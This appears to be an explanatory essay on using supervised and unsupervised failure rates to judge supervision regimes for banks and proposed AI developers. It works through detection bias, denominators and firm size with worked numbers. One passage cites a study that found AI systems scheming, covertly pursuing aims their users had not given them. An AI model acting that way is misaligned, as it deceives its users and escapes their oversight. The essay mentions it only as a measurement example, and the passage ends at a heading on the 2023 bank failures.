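# Comparing failure rates under supervision to judge whether a safety regime works

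## What supervision is, and what a comparison of failure rates is meant to prove

Supervision is oversight in which officials can demand non-public information from a firm and have discretion to act on what they learn. Governments use it most intensively in banking and nuclear power. In recent years several authors have proposed it for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. They base part of their case on the record of industries that already have supervisors. Critics cite the same record, pointing to supervised banks that collapsed. Judging between them requires comparing failure rates. A failure is the bad outcome, such as a bank's collapse or a serious accident, that a regime (the whole set of rules, supervisors and penalties) exists to prevent.

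### What a bank examiner does

Some harms, such as a factory's emissions, are easy to regulate because officials can measure them. Tarullo (2026) points out in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* that nobody can observe a bank's risk of failure, so a rule limiting every bank to a 1% risk would be impossible to enforce. Regulators therefore write rules about things they can observe. The most important is capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses first.

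Banks can obey such rules and still become riskier. Tarullo, a former governor of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, gives the example of credit lines, which are promises to lend on request. Under the first international capital rules, lines of up to one year required no capital, while longer ones did. Banks responded by writing a large share of their lines for just under a year. These lines complied with the rules but left the banks with more risk than regulators had presumably allowed for when they set the requirement at zero. After the financial crisis of 2007–2009, regulators imposed charges on all committed lines, and some banks are now said to offer "uncommitted" lines with an informal assurance that they will honour them. These lines do not appear in the banks' formal reports, so an official has to be inside the bank to find them.

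That official is the examiner, who reads loan files, tests the bank's risk models and can press the bank to change a practice that no rule forbids. Most of what examiners tell banks is not binding, but banks usually comply because the agencies can put pressure on them in other ways. Examiners generally rate each bank once a year on a scale from 1 (best) to 5, and a poor rating raises the bank's deposit insurance premium. The agencies can also hold up a merger, order a bank to stop an unsafe practice, or fine it.

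Supervision differs from the enforcement of fixed rules because supervisors use discretion, while enforcers decide only whether a firm has broken a rule. A building inspector also enters private premises, but to check compliance with a code, which Tarullo counts as rule enforcement. One-off approval, the method used for new medicines, involves judgement but concentrates it at a single moment. It suits banks badly because a bank can move its money into new and riskier lending soon after any approval. In their history of American bank supervision, Conti-Brown and Vanatta (2025) find its defining ethos in how officials manage rules and discretion.

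### Who proposes it for AI, and on what evidence

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills builds the proposal from the same two elements, information-gathering powers and discretion. A law would bar companies from training a model above some threshold of computing power unless they submitted to supervision. Supervisors would receive regular reports, ask for more when something worried them, and sit in on internal meetings. At first they might only spread good safety practice from one developer to another. If they found serious risks, they could delay a release, require changes to a model or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence.

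Wills calls supervision a "tested" approach and names aviation, nuclear power, food and drug safety, and environmental protection as fields that use it. The abstract of *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills's 2025 article behind the proposal, adds that supervisors often use their powers effectively. Neither the summary nor the abstract gives a failure rate for any of these fields.

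In a 2026 essay, Bennett argues for a more intensive version, "dedicated continuous supervision", in which regulators monitor a company all the time and some specialise in that company alone. Bennett's model is the Federal Reserve, which in 2014 assigned a team of 15 to 20 people to each of the eight most important US banking groups. As evidence, Bennett points out that finance and nuclear power have such regimes, and argues that they need them because the firms are complex, conditions change fast and accidents do great damage. Bennett concedes that a regime may exist for political reasons, and does not compare failures either.

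In a newspaper article, two professors at the Wharton School proposed bank-style examiners for AI companies. Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, doubts that this approach would work for AI. Koonin writes that bank supervision works because banks cannot escape it, since they need charters, deposit insurance and access to the central bank, whereas an AI company could move abroad or publish its models. Even though Koonin is sceptical about AI supervision, Koonin assumes that bank supervision works and gives no data to show it.

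The proposal with the most powerful backers is modeled on FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that every US brokerage firm must join. FINRA writes rules for its members, examines them and can expel them, while a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), approves the rules and hears appeals. Thomas (2026) proposed an equivalent for AI in April, in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*. Thomas (2026) reports in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* that by the end of July, Google, the head of Google DeepMind, Demis Hassabis, and the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had all taken up some version of it. In Thomas's design, examiners would audit a developer's work from the selection of training data to monitoring after release. Because the examiners would work for a private body, the design amounts to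 supervision in the full sense only if the government agency above them can obtain the same information and act on it.

Thomas cites long use and official opinion as evidence. Financial regulators have relied on such bodies since 1934, and the SEC has repeatedly concluded that their expertise, flexibility and low cost outweigh the danger that the industry will capture them. Thomas acknowledges scandals, including Bernie Madoff's fraud, but does not ask whether FINRA's members fail or cheat less often than other firms would. That would be hard to determine because membership is compulsory, so there are no ordinary American brokers outside FINRA to compare them with.

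### Rates, ratios and intervals

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by exposure, the amount of activity in which a failure could have happened. A common unit of exposure is the firm-year, one firm operating for one year. The comparison group is the set of firms used to estimate what would have happened to the supervised firms without supervision. The rate ratio is the supervised firms' failure rate divided by the comparison group's, so a value below 1 means that supervised firms fail less often.

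Suppose an industry has 300 firms and someone follows them for ten years. To keep the arithmetic simple, firms that fail still count for the full ten years.

| | Firms | Firm-years | Failures | Failures per 100 firm-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 200 | 2,000 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Comparison group | 100 | 1,000 | 10 | 1.0 |

Both groups had ten failures, but the supervised firms had twice the exposure, so they failed at half the rate (0.5 ÷ 1.0 = 0.5).

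Luck affects such counts. With one more storm or one fewer dishonest manager, the ten might have been seven or thirteen. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range. If the study were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true value. The usual approximation for a rate ratio divides the estimate by a factor to get the lower limit and multiplies it by the same factor to get the upper limit. The factor depends only on the two counts of failures. Here it is e^(1.96 × √(1/10 + 1/10)), or about 2.4, so the interval runs from 0.21 to 1.20. The data are therefore compatible with supervised firms failing at a fifth of the others' rate, and also with their failing somewhat more often. With four times as many firms and failures, the ratio would still be 0.5, but the interval would shrink to between 0.32 and 0.78, and chance alone would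 be a poor explanation for the difference.

The confidence interval accounts only for chance. If the two groups differed from the start, or if someone counted failures differently in each group, a larger sample narrows the interval but doesn't remove the bias.

### Two arguments from the same record

Supporters of supervision argue that it works because supervised firms fail less, while opponents cite the collapse of supervised banks as evidence that it does not. *Experts Everywhere* (2026), a blog post against the Wharton professors' proposal, is a clear example of the opposing argument. It lists Silvergate, Signature and First Republic, three US banks that failed in 2023 despite having examiners, and concludes that confidence in officials inside banks is misplaced.

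Both arguments omit the number of supervised firms that would have failed without supervision. In the example, 10 of the 200 supervised firms failed, but that figure alone doesn't show whether supervision helped. If 25 of them would have failed without it, supervision prevented 15 collapses. If 10 would have failed anyway, it prevented none. If only 6 would have failed, it did harm, perhaps because investors stopped asking questions once they knew that officials were watching.

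A comparison group at least provides an estimate of the missing number. If the supervised firms had failed at the comparison group's rate, 20 of them would have failed, so supervision prevented an estimated 10 failures. The accuracy of that estimate depends entirely on how closely the comparison group's failure rate matches the rate the supervised firms would have had without supervision. A list of collapsed banks provides no such estimate. Tarullo makes this point about the official inquiries into the 2023 failures, writing that when the only data come from failures, "one has no insight into successes". Hindsight makes the problem worse, because a decision that seemed difficult but reasonable at the time looks foolish once people know the bank failed.

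Some banks should fail even under a regime that is working as intended. Supervision strict enough to prevent every failure would choke off lending, so a sensible policy accepts a small number of them. Congress has never specified how small, so there is no official target to compare the actual rate with.

Still, the critics have a point, because a regime can halve the failure rate and still leave it too high. Tarullo judges that published studies, taken together, suggest that supervision has made banks safer. But three of the 30 largest US banks failed in quick succession in 2023, which he takes as a sign that supervision is not effective enough at dealing with serious weaknesses in banks that obey the rules.

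The comparison also depends on what "without supervision" means. Wills would use supervision only where no other kind of regulation can do the job, so the relevant alternative is a firm under fixed rules. Comparing supervised firms with firms under no rules at all would credit the supervisors with whatever fixed rules would have achieved on their own. That comparison could show that some kind of oversight is better than none, but it would show nothing about supervision in particular.

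### The premises behind "supervised firms fail less"

A rate ratio below 1 supports the conclusion that supervision works only if four premises hold.

**Failures are counted alike.** In 2008 and 2009 the US Treasury put more than $200 billion of capital into hundreds of banks, and Tarullo thinks that several very large ones might well have failed without it. A list of closed banks omits these rescued banks. If the government in the example had rescued five more supervised firms and none in the comparison group, counting rescues as failures would raise the supervised total to 15 and the rate ratio to 0.75.

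**Exposure is measured the same way for both groups.** Suppose the 200 firms came under supervision only at the start of the sixth year. Any firm that failed before then was never supervised, so the first five years could not contain a supervised failure and do not belong in the supervised group's exposure. Without them, the group has 1,000 firm-years and a failure rate of 1 per 100, and its apparent advantage disappears. Counting firm-years also gives a small local lender the same weight as a national bank, which may or may not suit the kind of failure being studied.

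Comparing failure rates isolates the effect of supervision only if the firms are otherwise comparable, and governments do not choose at random whom to supervise. Wills and Thomas would both begin with the computing power that a company uses in training, and Thomas suggests a threshold of 10²⁶ floating-point operations (elementary calculations). Every developer below that threshold would differ from the supervised ones in the respect that worries regulators. Supervised firms may also be subject to other parts of a regime that the comparison group lacks. US banks have capital rules, which should make them safer, and deposit insurance, which allows them to take more risk because depositors have less reason to care what the bank does with their money. The ratio of failure rates then measures the net effect of the whole regime.

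**The comparison needs large enough numbers.** FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, but Thomas expects an AI equivalent to have perhaps a dozen. Twelve developers over five years make 60 firm-years. At the comparison group's rate of 1 failure per 100 firm-years, we would expect 0.6 failures in that time, or 0.3 if supervision halved the rate. In both cases the most likely outcome is no failures, so a clean record would be very weak evidence that supervision worked.

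### Safer, or worth the cost

Even if all four premises hold and supervision halves the failure rate, that doesn't settle whether supervision is worth having, because a bank can be safe without being useful. A bank that held only US government bonds would have no risk of bad loans, but it would also lend nothing to households or businesses. Under Tarullo's standard for bank regulation, banks should therefore take risks up to the point where the benefits of more credit no longer make up for the damage from more failures.

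One can't judge this trade-off from a rate ratio without also knowing the rates. In the example, supervision lowers the rate from 1 failure per 100 firm-years to 0.5, which prevents one failure for every 200 firm-years of supervision. If failures were a hundred times rarer in both groups, the ratio would still be 0.5, but preventing one failure would take 20,000 firm-years of supervision, at the same salary cost per firm-year.

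For AI developers, the costs would include those salaries, and Thomas puts the pay of a good AI engineer at roughly $1 million a year. Wills adds drawbacks that are harder to price, since supervisors might block useful products and their access to company secrets would make them a target for hackers. The harms Thomas has in mind are catastrophes such as biological attacks and the sabotage of critical infrastructure. When the potential losses are that large, a rate ratio of 0.95 could justify an expensive regime, but a dozen developers would not produce enough failures in any reasonable time to distinguish 0.95 from 1.

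## Counting failures when supervision changes what gets noticed

A rate ratio can mislead even when it is calculated correctly, because it includes only the failures that someone noticed and recorded. Supervisors look for failures and make firms report them, so supervised firms may have more failures on record than other firms even if they don't fail more often.

### Choosing the event

An analyst can count serious failures, such as deaths or bank collapses, or incidents, which are recorded events that did harm or nearly did. Incidents are more frequent, so they provide more data, but mild events are more likely to go unnoticed.

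In AI data, the number of failures depends heavily on the severity threshold. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collects 487 publicly disclosed events involving AI agents, systems that act through software tools with some independence. Someone suffered a real consequence in only 184 of them. Most of the rest were demonstrations by researchers that an attack would work. Companies with mature programmes for disclosing such weaknesses are more visible in the registry, so counting demonstrations as failures would penalise them for their openness.

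Near misses, events that could have become failures but did not, raise a similar difficulty. The AI Incident Database, which volunteers build mostly from news articles, includes them. The OECD's monitor lists potential dangers separately as "hazards", and legal definitions differ again. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) treats the boundary between an incident and a near miss as unsettled. A near miss has no victim to complain, so a firm that isn't required to record it can easily leave it out. A comparison of firms should therefore count near misses only if both groups have similar reasons to record them.

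The analyst also needs to decide what counts as one failure, because one faulty model can harm thousands of people. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, looked for cases in which chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm among US users. The AI Incident Database had 12 matching entries for 2025. These represented somewhere between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful conversations, because a few entries covered whole classes of conversations. The OECD monitor had 77 matching entries for the same year, but only three separate cases remained after the researchers removed duplicates and general articles about the problem.

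Counting faults rather than people harmed can reverse a comparison. Suppose a supervised firm has one fault that harms 1,000 users, while an unsupervised firm with the same exposure has ten faults that harm 10 users each. The ratio of the supervised firm's rate to the unsupervised firm's is 0.1 if we count faults and 10 if we count users. The number of faults is the better measure of whether a regime stops defective products from reaching the public, while the number of people harmed is better for judging the damage. The usual confidence interval assumes that events are independent, but the 1,000 harms share one cause, so entering 1,000 into the formula would give a far narrower range than the data justify.

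Whatever the unit, the analyst should write down the rule before counting. Kumar and colleagues counted each event or campaign once, however many victims it had, and so merged 602 candidate reports into 487 records. Without such a rule, the count rises with the number of articles. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 AI incidents involving children, gives the same warning because a single product can generate many of the reports.

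### Recorded rates and true rates

The detection rate is the share of incidents that happen which end up in the record. It connects the figures an analyst has to the figures the analyst wants:

recorded rate = true rate × detection rate

Suppose supervised developers and a comparison group both have 10 true incidents per 100 million tasks, but 80% of incidents are recorded under supervision and only 25% without it.

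| Incidents per 100 million tasks | True rate | Detection rate | Recorded rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison group | 10 | 25% | 2.5 |
| Supervised, if supervision has no effect on safety | 10 | 80% | 8 |
| Supervised, if supervision halves the true rate | 5 | 80% | 4 |

If supervision has no effect on safety, supervised firms appear to be 3.2 times as dangerous as the others, and more data would not correct this bias. If supervision prevents half of all incidents, they still appear 1.6 times as dangerous. The two recorded rates would be equal only if supervision prevented 69% of incidents.

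Mengesha and colleagues list six stages that an incident must pass to enter a public database, which makes a gap of this size easier to believe. Someone has to be able to detect the harm, recognise AI as the cause and make a record. That record must reach a person who reports it, the database has to pick up the report, and the report has to fit the database's definition. If an incident has an 80% chance of passing each stage, 26% get through all six. If a supervisor makes the first four stages certain and the other two stay at 80%, 64% get through.

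US authorities publish how often each hospital's surgical patients develop blood clots. Bilimoria, Chung and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluation of surveillance bias and the validity of the venous thromboembolism quality measure*, used insurance claims for about 955,000 operations to compare hospitals by how often they scanned patients for clots. Per 1,000 patients, the quarter of hospitals that scanned least did 32 scans and recorded 5.0 clots, while the quarter that scanned most did 167 scans and recorded 13.5 clots. Higher clot rates could explain some of the extra scanning, since doctors order a scan when they suspect a clot. But hospitals with more accreditations and other marks of quality also recorded more clots than those with the fewest (6.4 per 1,000 against 4.8), even though they gave preventive treatment slightly more often.

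Extra scanning seems to turn up many clots that do little harm. *Timing of pharmacological thromboprophylaxis in severe traumatic brain injury*, a review of studies of brain-injured patients, gives a clot rate of 5.5% where doctors scanned only for a clinical reason and 20.7% in one group scanned twice a week. The patients and hospitals differed, so scanning may not explain the whole gap. Still, routine scanning does not reduce the number of clots that reach the lungs, which are the dangerous ones. Counting only those would probably make the rate depend less on how often each hospital scanned.

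Supervision can have the same effect on records that firms keep themselves. In the late 1980s, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety agency, imposed multi-million-dollar fines on a few large plants for poor recordkeeping. The injury rates that very large manufacturing plants reported then more than doubled, according to Levine's (2012) testimony to Congress, *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*. The plants are unlikely to have become twice as dangerous.

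The bias can also go the other way. In late 1981 inspectors began checking plants' injury records to decide which ones to inspect, which gave plants a reason to record fewer injuries. Ruser and Smith (1988) compared reported injury rates before and after the change at 3,059 plants that inspectors had not visited. Rates fell by 5–14% where the new procedure could apply, relative to other states and industries. Some plants may have become safer to avoid a visit, but the result also fits critics' prediction that plants would hide injuries. An analyst therefore can't assume the direction of the bias without knowing what officials do with the reports, because fining firms for gaps in their records pushes the detection rate up, while singling out firms with high counts pushes it down.

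AI developers' own figures have this weakness too. OpenAI and Anthropic publish counts of banned accounts and reported abuse, but as *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points out, companies that invest more in detection find more violations. Automated monitoring also misses incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. A developer without a good channel for complaints might never hear of many such incidents.

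### When the supervisor declares the failure

In some industries, a failure is recorded only when an official decides that it has happened. Officially, a bank usually fails when an authority closes it, and a stricter supervisor may close it sooner. The analyst is then counting the supervisor's own decisions, so supervision does more than help people notice failures.

The same problem arises with milder events. *Do Strict Regulators Increase the Transparency of Banks?* (Costello, Granja and Weber, 2019) found that strict regulators are more likely to make banks restate, or correct, their quarterly financial reports. If restatements were counted as reporting failures, the count would be higher under strict regulators even if their banks misreported no more often than others. Counting orders to delay an AI model's release as failures would be just as misleading, because the developer with the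 most orders might simply have the most attentive supervisor.

One solution is to define failure by a condition that a firm can meet without any official decision, such as a bank's losses exceeding its capital, but the analyst must then rely on the bank's accounts. According to *Financial statements and reality*, an analysis of revisions to banks' quarterly reports, banks with new difficulties often understate them significantly, and examinations play a large part in correcting the figures. Without examiners, some banks that met the condition would therefore not be counted. Losses to customers or creditors are a safer measure because the people who bear them have a reason to report them.

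### News reports against mandatory reports

Most public data on AI incidents come from the news, so detection depends on what journalists find interesting. Self-driving cars are a rare case where such data can be checked, because California requires every company testing them on public roads to report each collision within ten days, whether or not journalists notice it. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared those reports with the self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database.

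They give the overlap as 85 months, but the dates they state, January 2019 to February 2025, span only 74. The database had at most 4 incidents in any month, while the state received as many as 22 collision reports. The correlation between the two monthly series was 0.123, on a scale where 1 means a perfect positive linear relationship and 0 means none. Because news coverage takes time, the researchers also shifted one series against the other by up to six months. The best match, at two months, had a correlation of 0.199, which was still not statistically significant.

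They then used each source separately to sort the months into six phases, such as "rapid expansion", based on the level of incidents and whether it was rising. The two sources put a month in the same phase 15.3% of the time, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa measures agreement as a share of the possible improvement over chance, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Here kappa was (15.3 − 9.7) ÷ (100 − 9.7), or 0.062.

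The operator Cruise took its cars off the road in October 2023 after one of them struck a pedestrian and dragged the victim about 20 feet. Cruise's collisions in the state record then fell to almost nothing, but the average level of incidents in the AI Incident Database was higher in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before. The researchers attribute this to press coverage. The rise was small enough to be chance, but an analyst using only that database would have found no sign that the suspension had reduced collisions.

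The test has weaknesses. The news-based series included some incidents outside California, some involving Teslas under human supervision, and some that were not collisions, such as allegations that Tesla had misrepresented its software. And with so few events a month, the series would correlate only weakly with the true total even if it were a random sample. The correlation of 0.123 therefore doesn't measure how many collisions journalists missed, but it is low enough to rule out using the database as a substitute for mandatory reports.

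Public incident databases can still show that a kind of failure occurs and how it happens. Mengesha and colleagues also use them to set a lower bound on harm. But they are a poor basis for comparing supervised developers with others. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, warns that such databases over-represent large, English-speaking companies. Proposals to supervise developers based on computing power would cover many of those companies, so the supervised group would have a higher detection rate even before supervision began.

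Following each developer over time solves only part of the problem, because detection is likely to change when supervision starts. Mengesha and colleagues argue that biases cancel out of a trend as long as they stay stable. If the detection rate in the example rose from 25% to 80% as supervision began, a developer whose true rate halved would see its recorded incidents rise by 60%, from 2.5 to 4.

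### Making detection equal

For a fair comparison, the analyst needs a source whose completeness does not depend on supervision, but that source can miss incidents. If 30% of incidents came to light in both groups, true rates of 10 and 5 would appear as 3 and 1.5, and the rate ratio would still be 0.5.

Workplace inspectors often find that a firm's injury log is incomplete and order it to do better, so injuries in the log can rise after a visit that made the workplace safer. When Levine and two colleagues studied inspections in California, they instead used workers' compensation claims, because an inspection does not change the incentives for recording those. They found that inspected firms had 9.4% fewer injuries than similar firms. Workers don't claim for every injury, but that matters little if they claim for the same share of injuries at inspected firms as elsewhere. Most research on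 the subject has relied on weaker data. In an evidence review, the US Department of Labor noted that most of the analyses it examined used injuries that firms had reported themselves.

A later trial of federal inspections measured injuries with OSHA's own data. According to Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by the trial's funder, selection for inspection reduced serious injuries by 3%, just short of statistical significance. If inspections also made the records 5% more complete, the true injury rate would have fallen to 0.97 ÷ 1.05 of its former level, a drop of almost 8%. The right figure for completeness is unknown. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that OSHA does not know how much its efforts improve injury reporting. The two trials also covered different firms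 and programmes, so we can't attribute the gap between 3% and 9.4% to the choice of records alone.

Deaths are harder to hide than injuries, but records still miss some. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) estimates that the main international record includes 62–81% of migrant deaths but only 53–72% of fatal incidents. The death count is more complete, so the missing incidents must have killed fewer people on average than the recorded ones. Deaths are also rare in most industries, which leaves the analyst with few events to compare.

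Deaths and claims have an extra drawback for AI. A death certificate may record a suicide without mentioning the chatbot the person had been talking to. Lawsuits name the chatbot, but *Underwriting the Agent Economy* cautions that the number filed reflects how lawyers respond to AI as well as how much harm it does.

An outsider could also search for incidents in the same way at every firm. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) used public posts on X to find cases of AI systems scheming, meaning that they covertly pursued aims their users had not given them. This method relies on reports from users rather than developers, but people who work under confidentiality rules can't post what they see, and less technical users may not recognise scheming. If one developer sells mostly to companies and another to hobbyists, the hobbyists' posts will make their developer look worse. An auditor could avoid this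 by drawing a random sample of tasks from every developer and reviewing them all the same way, but developers outside the regime would have to agree to hand over their logs.

### Estimating what both lists missed

When equal detection is out of reach, an analyst can try to estimate the detection rate and correct for it. Capture-recapture, a method that ecologists use to count animals, does this from the overlap between two lists. Suppose that a supervisor's files contain 40 incidents, insurers' files contain 30, and 12 incidents appear in both. The supervisor's files therefore include 12 of the insurers' 30, or 40%. If they include the same share of all incidents, then 40 is 40% of the total, and about 100 incidents happened. The general formula is:

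total ≈ (events in list A × events in list B) ÷ events in both

The two lists together contain 58 different incidents (40 + 30 − 12), so an estimated 42 appear in neither.

*Under-reporting of non-fatal occupational injuries among precarious and non-precarious workers in Sweden* applies the method to two national sources, which recorded 70,063 and 44,075 work injuries, with 31,189 appearing in both. The formula gives a total of about 99,000, or 16,000 more than the two lists contained. Adjusting for workers' age, sex and country of birth lowers the estimate of missing injuries to 13,522. The paper also estimates under-reporting separately for people in precarious jobs (22.6%) and those in standard employment (15%). A comparison of supervised and unsupervised firms would also need a separate estimate for each group.

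The method assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that an incident's presence in one does not affect its chance of being in the other. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, a Norwegian study, illustrates how this assumption can fail. When someone dies at work and the police and labour inspectorate learn of it, the doctor who signs the death certificate probably hears of it too, and is then more likely to record the death as work-related. Such a link makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too small. If it raised the overlap in the example from 12 to 20, the estimate would fall from 100 to 60.

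*Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* gives three further conditions. Every event must have the same chance of appearing in a given list, the population must not change during the count, and the analyst must match the lists correctly. Matching is hard when one list counts faults and the other counts victims. If the analyst failed to match 2 of the 12 shared incidents, the estimate would rise to 120.

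An analyst cannot tell from two lists alone whether they are independent. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, a review of studies that use such records, therefore recommends at least three. This matters particularly when supervision makes the lists dependent. If a supervisor passes incident reports to insurers, the lists overlap more for supervised firms than for others. In the example, the analyst would estimate 60 incidents at supervised firms and 100 in a comparison group with the same exposure, and conclude that supervision had prevented 40% of incidents when it had prevented none.

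The existing AI databases would make a poor pair of lists. Mengesha and colleagues think the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor probably draw on much the same news, so the overlap would make the record look more complete than it is. Kumar and colleagues warn that duplicates among their sources can't be used to work out how many events nobody disclosed. A better pair would combine news reports with a list compiled without them, such as insurance claims or confidential reports from users.

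## Choosing the denominator and allowing for firm size

An analyst who has counted incidents fairly still has to choose what to divide them by. When supervised firms are much larger than the rest, as they often are, that choice can determine which group looks safer.

Suppose that in one year four supervised AI developers have 12 incidents in 600 million tasks, while 40 unsupervised developers have 20 incidents in 100 million tasks. The supervised developers average 3 incidents per firm against 0.5 for the others, a rate ratio of 6, which makes them look more dangerous. But they have 2 incidents per 100 million tasks against 20 for the others, a ratio of 0.1, which makes them look safer. Chance can't explain the reversal, because both 95% intervals exclude 1 (2.9 to 12.3 for the per-firm ratio and 0.05 to 0.20 for the per-task ratio).

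### What each denominator measures

Incidents per firm-year measure how many incidents a government can expect in a year from a typical firm of each kind. This denominator suits events that depend little on how busy a firm is. For example, a thief who wants a developer's best model needs to steal it only once, however many tasks customers give it.

Customers can use incidents per task to judge how likely a piece of work is to go wrong, and governments can use the same rate to estimate how the number of incidents would change if work moved from one group of firms to the other. If the supervised firms took over the other firms' 100 million tasks and kept their current rate, those tasks would produce 2 incidents instead of 20.

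However, some tasks are more dangerous than others. Suppose that incidents happen only when a model can change live computer systems, and that the supervised firms ran 60 million such tasks and the other firms ran 50 million. The supervised firms then had 20 incidents per 100 million risky tasks and the others had 40, a ratio of 0.5. The supervised firms' tenfold advantage therefore combines a factor of five from a safer mix of work and a factor of two from handling risky tasks more safely.

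Whether to make this adjustment depends on why the mix differs. If the supervised firms sold mostly harmless chatbots before supervision began, the supervisor didn't cause the difference, and risky tasks are the better denominator. But if the supervisor persuaded them to withdraw dangerous features, the adjustment would remove part of the effect the analyst wants to measure. Similarly, if an examiner gets a bank to make fewer risky loans, measuring failures per dollar of risky loans leaves out the benefit of that reduction.

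Counting people harmed instead of incidents could reverse the conclusion again, for example if the average incident harmed 500 people at a supervised firm and 10 at an unsupervised one.

| Measure | Supervised | Unsupervised | Rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents per firm | 3 | 0.5 | 6 |
| Incidents per 100 million tasks | 2 | 20 | 0.1 |
| Incidents per 100 million risky tasks | 20 | 40 | 0.5 |
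| People harmed per 100 million tasks | 1,000 | 200 | 5 |

### How incidents grow with size

Dividing by tasks assumes that a firm with twice as many tasks will have twice as many incidents. Road safety researchers have found that accidents often don't increase proportionally like this. Nordback, Marshall and Janson (2014) warn that ranking intersections by collisions per vehicle can mislead and waste money, because it doesn't account for how collisions increase with traffic. In a research summary, the California DMV (2020) explains why drivers' accidents aren't proportional to their mileage either. People who drive little do much of it on crowded city streets, while people who drive a lot spend most of their miles on freeways, where driving is simpler. Someone who drives half as far as another person therefore has considerably more than half as many accidents.

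A simple formula covers these cases:

expected incidents = c × exposure^b

Here c sets the general level of danger and the exponent b describes the effect of size. If b is 1, incidents grow in proportion to exposure. If b is 0.5, they grow with the square root of exposure, so a firm with four times the exposure has twice the incidents. If b is 0, size does not affect the number of incidents. To allow for size, the analyst divides the ratio of incidents per firm by the ratio of the firms' sizes raised to the power b.

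In the example, each supervised firm handles 150 million tasks and each unsupervised firm 2.5 million, so the supervised firms are 60 times larger. If incidents rise with the square root of firm size, the supervised firms should have √60, or about 7.7, times as many incidents per firm. They have 6 times as many, so the adjusted ratio is 6 ÷ √60, or about 0.77.

| Exponent b | Expected incidents per supervised firm, relative to an unsupervised one | Adjusted rate ratio |
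|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6 |
| 0.44 | 6 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 7.7 | 0.77 |
| 1 | 60 | 0.1 |
| 1.2 | 136 | 0.04 |

The supervised firms do better than expected only if b is above 0.44. When b is 0.5, their advantage is already too small to distinguish from chance, since the interval around 0.77 runs from 0.38 to 1.58.

The exponent could plausibly be low or high. If the analyst counts each fault once, however many people it affects, a busy firm will keep running into faults already on the list, and its count will grow more slowly than its use. A large firm can also afford a better safety team. But large firms are more complex and attract more attackers. Elvik concludes in *Can a safety-in-numbers effect and a hazard-in-numbers effect co-exist in the same data?* that accidents can rise both more slowly and faster than traffic within a single data set, so an analyst shouldn't expect one exponent to fit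 every kind of incident.

### Estimating the exponent

Taking logarithms turns the formula into a straight line with slope b:

ln(expected incidents) = ln(c) + b × ln(exposure)

*Are the Largest Banking Organizations Operationally More Risky?* (Curti, Frame and Mihov, 2020) fitted such a line to the 38 largest US banking groups, using almost 300,000 losses between 2001 and 2016 from causes such as fraud, system failures and mis-selling. A group with 1% more assets had 1.2% higher dollar losses, an exponent of 1.2. A group ten times larger would therefore lose about 16 times as much, or 58% more per dollar of assets.

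Counts of rare incidents need a different method because zero has no logarithm, and at least half of the unsupervised firms in the example had no incidents. Poisson regression avoids this problem by modelling the expected count, which is always above zero. The analyst has to enter the logarithm of exposure as an ordinary variable so that the regression estimates its coefficient, b. The usual shortcut, which Abraham and colleagues used for the miles driven by autonomous cars, is to enter it as an "offset", but this fixes b at 1 without testing that value.

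Exposure should also be a count, such as the number of tasks, rather than a market share or an amount per customer. Elvik shows that rates and shares can make safety in numbers appear where there is none. Random errors in the exposure figures have a similar effect, because they make b look smaller than it is.

Suppose the 40 unsupervised firms differ in size. Twenty handle 1 million tasks each and have 7 incidents in total, while the other twenty handle 4 million each and have 13. The larger firms have four times the exposure and 13 ÷ 7, or 1.86, times the incidents, so b is ln(1.86) ÷ ln(4), or 0.45. Extending the line to 150 million tasks gives 3.3 expected incidents per firm. The supervised firms averaged 3, so the adjusted ratio is 0.91.

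That figure is close to worthless because, with only 20 incidents, the 95% interval for b runs from −0.2 to 1.1, and over that range the adjusted ratio falls from 15 to 0.07. More data would narrow the interval but leave a deeper problem, which is that there are no observations of unsupervised firms between 4 million tasks, the size of the largest one, and 150 million. The relationship between firm size and incidents could change anywhere in that range.

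Adding the supervised firms to the regression doesn't separate the effect of size from the effect of supervision. All four are the same size, so their records fit an exponent of 1 and a tenfold benefit from supervision just as well as an exponent of 0.5 and a small benefit. If they differed in size, the analyst could estimate a slope among them, but it would only show how failures grow with size under supervision. Curti and colleagues' result has this limit because every group in their data had a supervisor and at least $50 billion in assets. They also cite research which finds that the largest groups get more intensive supervision and are less risky as a result. If the extra supervision reduced losses, the exponent without it would have been higher than 1.2.

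The analyst therefore needs some unsupervised firms about as large as the supervised ones. A law that covers every developer above a threshold of computing power could leave no such firms, at least among the largest. In that case, it is more honest to report the adjusted ratio for a range of exponents, and the exponent at which the conclusion changes (0.44 here), than to report the ratio for only one.

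### The US bank failures of 2023

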